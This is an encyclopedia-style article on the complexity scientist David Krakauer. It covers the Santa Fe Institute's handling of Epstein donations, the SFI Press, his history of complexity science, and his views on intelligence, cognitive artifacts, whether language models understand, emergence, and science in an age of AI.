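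SFI also had to account for money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he had given SFI $275,000 over the years. SFI accepted $25,000 of this in 2010, two years after he pleaded guilty to soliciting a minor for prostitution and five years before Krakauer became president.

In December 2019, SFI gave $25,000 to a Santa Fe center for survivors of sexual violence and said it "strongly condemns Epstein's criminal actions" (Santa Fe Institute, *SFI gives $25K to Solace Crisis Treatment Center*, 2019). The sum equaled the 2010 gift but did not cover the other $250,000. A commission of the New Mexico Legislature later discussed Epstein's donations in an interim report, according to the advocacy site Uncovering the Epstein Network (*An Official Report Called a Close Epstein Associate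 a Neuroscientist*, 2026).

### The SFI Press

Krakauer is publisher and editor in chief of the SFI Press, which began publishing during his presidency. Its first book, *History, Big History, & Metahistory* (2017), is about how far back history should go and whether historians need to know some physics and biology to write it. *Worlds Hidden in Plain Sight* (2019), which Krakauer edited, collects accessible essays from SFI's first three decades. The contributors include the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the computer scientist John Holland.

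*The Complex Alternative* (2021), which he edited with the physicist Geoffrey West, was riskier. It collects articles, interviews and discussions by complexity scientists from the early days of the COVID-19 pandemic to the fall of 2021. Krakauer wanted to publish what they thought at the time, whereas scientists usually write about an event afterward, when they know roughly who was right. He expected the contributors to be wrong "at least half the time", according to SFI Press' *In the Media*. This makes the book more useful as a record of how experts reason under uncertainty than as a guide to the pandemic.

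His largest editorial project is *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, a four-volume set that SFI published between May and December 2024. It reprints older papers with introductions by present-day researchers, and the last volume covers 1989 to 2000. SFI sells the hardcovers and paperbacks at cost. SFI Press says there are no ebooks because of the rights needed to reprint the papers electronically.

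By choosing papers for a set like this, the press also makes a claim about who belongs to the field. The set includes Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (1948), which founded information theory. Shannon's contemporaries knew him as a mathematician and electrical engineer, but the press now presents him as an early complexity scientist. This is reasonable in that complexity scientists rely on his work, and Krakauer's theory of individuality uses Shannon's measures throughout. But linguists, geneticists and engineers rely on it too, so while the paper is good evidence that complexity scientists share tools, it is much weaker evidence that they share a field.

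All 20 advisers on an older list from SFI Press had positions at SFI, including trustees such as Miller, McKinnon and the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They know the material well, but a reader who wants a skeptical history of complexity science will need another source.

### *The Complex World*

Krakauer's account of the field appeared in the first volume of *Foundational Papers*, and SFI then published it separately as *The Complex World* (2024). He argues that complexity science descends from the nineteenth-century study of machines, both engineered and evolved. In the twentieth century that study became a science of emergent systems, which combines evolution, computation, nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics.

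Each of the four has a nineteenth-century precursor. Darwin and Wallace explained how bodies could come to look engineered without an engineer. Charles Babbage designed a programmable calculating machine. James Clerk Maxwell analyzed governors, the devices that keep an engine running at a steady speed. Physicists who studied steam engines worked out laws of heat, which others later explained by the average behavior of huge numbers of molecules.

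Someone studying how a bacterium swims toward sugar might want to use evolution, computation, statistical physics and nonlinear dynamics together. Evolution explains why the bacterium has the equipment to find sugar. It steers by comparing the amount of sugar it senses now with the amount a few seconds ago, which is a simple computation. Statistical physics explains how the random arrival of sugar molecules limits the precision of its measurements. Nonlinear dynamics deals with disproportionate effects, such as its motors abruptly changing direction after a small change in an internal signal.

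Unlike a falling rock, the bacterium also has something like a purpose. Krakauer contrasts the "purposeless universe" of physics with the living world. In his 2024 interview he said that physicists find compact laws because nature has symmetries, while life is a long series of broken symmetries, or "frozen accidents". His example is the sequence of bases in DNA. Many other sequences were chemically possible, but only some of them evolved, and organisms have passed those on since. A theory of life therefore has to account for history as well as laws.

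SFI Press calls complexity science the first scientific framework for understanding the purposeful universe. That seems too strong unless cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, counts as early complexity science. In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics were already trying to explain purpose through feedback.

In *Complexity sciences*, published before Krakauer's book, Li Vigni argues that the four traditions have not become one field. He calls complexity a "scientific platform", where different specialties meet on flexible common ground and pursue shared or parallel goals. This description fits SFI well, since most of its faculty have their main jobs at other institutions. He has also argued that complexity science never became an independent profession able to train its own successors.

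Krakauer could reply that he defines the field by its subject, adaptive agents, so it doesn't matter where its members work. The history in *The Complex World* partly supports him by showing that the four traditions have common roots. But traditions with common roots don't necessarily share a theory, and biophysicists already use all four to study bacteria without calling themselves complexity scientists.

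Krakauer discussed the brain with the podcast host Paul Middlebrooks in The Transmitter's *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*. The brain would be a better test. If complexity scientists could derive the brain's behavior from that of its neurons, using principles that also worked for an economy or an ant colony, it would be much harder to call their field a platform.

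## Views on intelligence and artificial intelligence

Krakauer uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new problems with few resources, such as time, energy and ideas. Knowing a lot or being very good at one task isn't enough. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), he and his co-authors, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and the SFI computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, illustrate the difference with a calculator. It does arithmetic far better than any person, using efficient methods that engineers built into it. But it can't draw an analogy between two of those methods or adapt one to a new purpose, so they call it capable but not intelligent. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic, but can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas.

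One of their examples of such an idea is the inverse-square law. The gravitational pull between two objects falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and to a ninth when it triples. Electric forces and the spread of sound follow the same pattern, so someone who understands it can reuse it with little extra effort.

The definition doesn't settle which resource matters most. A child who memorizes the multiplication table answers faster than one who works out each product by adding, but has more to remember. Krakauer would presumably favor a third child, who sees that 7 × 8 is twice 7 × 4 and so needs few facts and little time. Such cases are easy to judge in a classroom but much harder with machines, which may use a lot of one resource and little of another.

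### Tools that leave people more or less able

Krakauer also thinks that part of human intelligence lies in objects. A cognitive artifact is a made object or notation that changes how people solve problems, such as an abacus, a map or a Rubik's Cube. He calls an artifact complementary if using it makes people better at a task even without it, and competitive if using it leaves them worse off than before when it is taken away. Practiced abacus users can often calculate by picturing the beads, while drivers who always follow satellite navigation may never learn their way around.

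He worries that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, are of the competitive kind. In a 2016 essay, which the Santa Fe Institute summarized, he similarly warned that apps and recommendation systems could weaken people's ability to explore options and use their own judgment.

But he hasn't always grouped LLMs with tools like satellite navigation. In 2023 he told the Santa Fe Institute that they were like an abacus, only more autonomous, and could "augment our intelligence". The two views are compatible if the distinction depends on how people use a tool. A student who has an LLM write her essay is using it like satellite navigation, but if she asks it to find weaknesses in her argument, she may become a better writer.

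Research on people working with AI gives his worry some indirect support. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams did better when the person knew more than the AI. In a study of management consultants, novices' performance fell by 19 percentage points on tasks where the AI was unreliable, while experts could spot and ignore its bad suggestions. These experiments measured how people performed while using AI, whereas Krakauer's test is how they perform afterward without it. But if people need expertise to use AI well, a tool that keeps novices from acquiring it would do them lasting harm.

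### What the Rubik's Cube shows about expertise

Krakauer has studied two puzzles as cognitive artifacts with the computer scientists Gülce Kardeş and Joshua Grochow. The first was the Soma Cube, whose seven pieces fit together into a larger cube. Their 2025 paper, *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, treats mechanisms of intelligence as whatever makes a task less difficult, and connects the puzzle's computational difficulty to the strategies people use on it.

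The three then turned to competitive Rubik's Cube solving, where two decades of records provided a rare long-term quantitative history of human expertise. They studied sighted solvers on cubes with three squares per side, the standard size, up to seven, and blindfolded solvers on cubes with three to five. A standard cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and any of them can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. People can't find such short solutions in a competition. The best solvers instead recognize a pattern and carry out a memorized sequence of moves, which they call an algorithm.

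In both kinds of competition, performance improved along exponential curves, with large early gains and smaller later ones. Progress slowed for years at a time, then sped up once solvers had accumulated enough new algorithms. Blindfolded solvers also have to memorize the cube before they start, many by imagining the pieces along a route through a familiar building. Their times on all three sizes of cube improved together in the first eight years, which suggests that they were sharing memory techniques as well as algorithms.

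A simple model shows why algorithms help so much. Suppose a solver starts 20 moves from the solution. Each move brings the cube one step closer with probability p and takes it one step further away with probability 1 − p. The average progress per move is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the expected number of moves is about

20 / (2p − 1)

A perfect solver (p = 1) needs 20 moves. The number rises to 40 at p = 0.75 and 100 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 the solver makes no progress on average. Learning more algorithms raises p, and weak solvers gain the most. The model is crude because many real algorithms disturb the cube before restoring it, so a move that looks like a mistake can be part of a good plan.

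The study fits Krakauer's view of artifacts better than his definition of intelligence. The cube leaves people with skills they can pass on, as a complementary artifact should. But these experts improve by memorizing more and searching less, and he and his co-authors criticize LLMs for doing "more with more". He could reply that algorithms are economical because each covers a great many positions, which seems right about the people who invent them. A competitor who learns 100 of them from a website, however, shows more capability than intelligence by his own standard.

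### Whether language models understand

Krakauer's best-known work on AI is *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey of the dispute over whether LLMs understand language. It describes one side as impressed by the models' fluency and high test scores. The other side holds that a system trained to predict words learns the form of language without its meaning. For example, an LLM can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

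They doubted that tests designed for people could settle the matter. A model called BERT had come close to human performance on a reasoning test that involved choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed those clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Larger models can exploit subtler clues, which people may never notice.

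Mitchell and Krakauer argued that human understanding rests on compact models of cause and effect. Ptolemy predicted the movements of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Each step made the account simpler or gave it a clearer cause. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that LLMs might have a new kind of understanding, suited to problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes.

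Mitchell and Krakauer also cited a poll in which 51% of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the poll and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), though Krakauer later said "we surveyed AI researchers", which makes it sound like his and Mitchell's. Mitchell and Krakauer gave the number of respondents as 480, but Michael and colleagues reported results only for the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. Of these respondents, 58% were in the United States, and together they made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The poll is decent evidence that the field was divided in 2022, but it is not a reliable measure of the exact split.

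Krakauer was more definite on his own. In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023), he distinguished two kinds of understanding. One is coordination, as when he asks for a spoon and someone passes it, and he agreed that LLMs can do this. The other, constructive understanding, is harder. An example is learning some calculus and then applying it to a problem the teacher never mentioned, which he thought LLMs probably couldn't do. He also said that a person who hears about a trolley rolling toward a cat pictures the scene and might ask about friction or the wheels, whereas GPT-4 had no model of physics. He then allowed that such a model might be implicit in its data, though he thought GPT-4 didn't use it. Outsiders could barely inspect GPT-4's workings, so these claims were hard to verify.

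Critics have objected to the terms of this debate. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither defined understanding nor said how to evaluate it, and proposes a framework based on the questions a system can answer and explain. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" mistake one real feature of LLMs for the whole, and that people should distinguish the initial training from the finished system. Krakauer's remark that GPT-4 was "just finding correlations across words" is open to the same objection. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) propose that LLMs build their own form of understanding from text. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested something close to this in 2022, but Krakauer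 gave the idea little attention in his interviews.

### Emergence

In the 2025 paper, Krakauer and his co-authors discussed the claim that LLMs develop "emergent" abilities as they grow. AI researchers usually call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly or unexpectedly. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

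Jumps like this can come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only about 6% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily to 90%, its score for whole answers rises to about 66%. A follow-up study found that some apparent jumps became gradual under more continuous measures, though other researchers doubt that scoring explains all of them.

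Krakauer and colleagues think that suddenness is irrelevant to emergence. A half-written program may do nothing until a programmer adds the last line, but nobody calls the result emergent. They define emergence as a reorganization of a system that makes it possible to predict the system's behavior from a shorter description. For example, engineers can use pressure and other bulk properties to predict how water flows without following each molecule. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining.

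They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
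- **Novel bases:** it finds a small internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- **Generalization:** abilities from one task help it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence is harder to establish in systems that learn. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so any complexity in a wave has to come from their interactions. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, because they absorb structure from a complicated environment. If training has put an ability into an LLM piece by piece, the ability is not necessarily emergent. To find out whether it is, researchers have to examine the inside of the network as well as its answers.

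The most suggestive case Krakauer and his colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal model of the board, which nobody had shown it. But researchers in another study described this model as a large set of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and his colleagues conclude that LLMs show at best emergent capability, and that nobody has demonstrated emergent intelligence in them.

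Their insistence on looking inside AI systems is sensible and would improve much of the writing on AI, but they are less strict about people. They count human intelligence as emergent partly because we can predict what people do from their beliefs and desires, without any neuroscience. Users predict chatbots in much the same way, such as by assuming that a chatbot wants to be helpful. The paper also cites researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, who found enormously complex mechanisms behind simple answers from an LLM, but a neuron-by-neuron account of a person answering the same question would also be long.

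### How the argument holds up in 2026

AI's results in mathematics are the hardest test of Krakauer's position so far. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers on October 6, 2026, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed on November 20. Lin Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that the machines responsible now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived.

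These results are strong evidence against some of what Krakauer said in 2023. No library contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so "a kind of steampunk mechanical library" is no longer a good description of what AI can do. His example of constructive understanding was applying some calculus to an unfamiliar problem, and the proof goes far beyond that. The results count less against the 2025 paper, which predicted that many of AI's capabilities would exceed human ones and allowed that LLMs might be extraordinarily useful on problems that need brute force.

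The proofs provide less evidence about economy of means, because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones but doesn't measure how much computing went into finding the proof. Under Krakauer's definition, it would matter whether the machine reached the proof through a few powerful ideas or an enormous search. A new concept in the proof that mathematicians or the machine could reuse on other problems would be good evidence that the machine relied on a few powerful ideas.

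LLMs have become much cheaper to run for the same quality of answer. This makes them more intelligent in one of Krakauer's senses if they need less computation, but not if chips or electricity have become cheaper. The cost of training can also be counted in different ways. If a company spends $1 billion to train a model that then answers 100 billion questions, one can count the whole billion or one cent per answer. LLMs do learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, as Krakauer emphasizes, but people also start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. He and his co-authors acknowledge that LLMs have had no such selection for efficiency.

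Krakauer and his colleagues regard learning from instructions as the most distinctively human ability. In the research they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between symbols, each for a different context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, that helped them infer which context they were in. People could also develop this pattern within minutes from a spoken explanation. Krakauer and his colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown this kind of "instruction-mediated emergence" in an LLM.

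Yet LLMs do learn from instructions in a loose sense. A user can explain the rules of an invented game in a prompt, and a model can often play it at once. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change the activity inside the network, which is the fairer comparison with the hippocampus. Researchers can test whether that activity reorganizes into something simpler. Of the three developments, this one is the most relevant to the definition, because learning from a few sentences of instruction takes about as few resources as learning can.

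Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* complains more generally that people keep reserving "intelligence" for whatever machines can't yet do. A century ago, the word would have included fast calculation and a good memory. The complaint isn't quite fair to Krakauer, because a machine could meet his standard by becoming economical enough. But the 2025 paper ends by calling intelligence "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability". Unless he says what would count as understanding in a machine, no performance could prove him wrong. Mitchell still thinks the difference between human and machine intelligence is real. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discussed why AI doesn't think or reason as people do and how to measure what it does instead.

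### Risk and the future of science

Krakauer has worried less about AI attacking people than about people coming to depend on it. In the 2016 essay he wrote that the deep question was not how to prevent a superintelligence from harming humanity but "how we will reckon with our hybrid nature", the mixture of minds and tools that people have become. Both questions can be deep, however, and his own distinction gives a reason to take the first one seriously. A system that is capable enough can do damage without being economical or understanding anything, and he agrees that AI is very capable.

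Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* (2020) reported Krakauer's concern that machines might produce a science that no one really understands. His November 2026 Nautilus essay with Christopher Kempes is more optimistic. It considers what scientists would do if an alien species arrived already knowing everything. Krakauer and Kempes expect that people would be busy for generations, first learning to communicate with the aliens, then studying what they knew and arguing about what it meant. They think a superintelligent AI would leave scientists with similar work. Technology aims at useful results, they argue, while science often aims at understanding.

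They support this with three cases in which people kept doing something after machines outdid them. Chess is more popular than ever, although computers have long been unbeatable, and grandmasters now use them as coaches. Cars haven't made marathons pointless. Swiss watchmakers survived cheap and accurate quartz watches by making ever more ingenious mechanical ones.

The comparison with watches is less comforting than Kempes and Krakauer intend. As they say, quartz devastated the Swiss watch industry before it recovered by selling craftsmanship to people who didn't need a better way to tell the time. Governments mostly pay for science because they expect cures, crops and technology from it. If machines supply those, the desire to understand may keep science going, but with far fewer paid scientists.

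In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) starts from a similar view of the purpose of science and gets further on the practical question of when to delegate work to AI. He would let scientists delegate a task if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the results, and if accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The first condition resembles Krakauer's test for cognitive artifacts, applied to a whole profession, because it requires scientists to keep the skills they would need without the machine.
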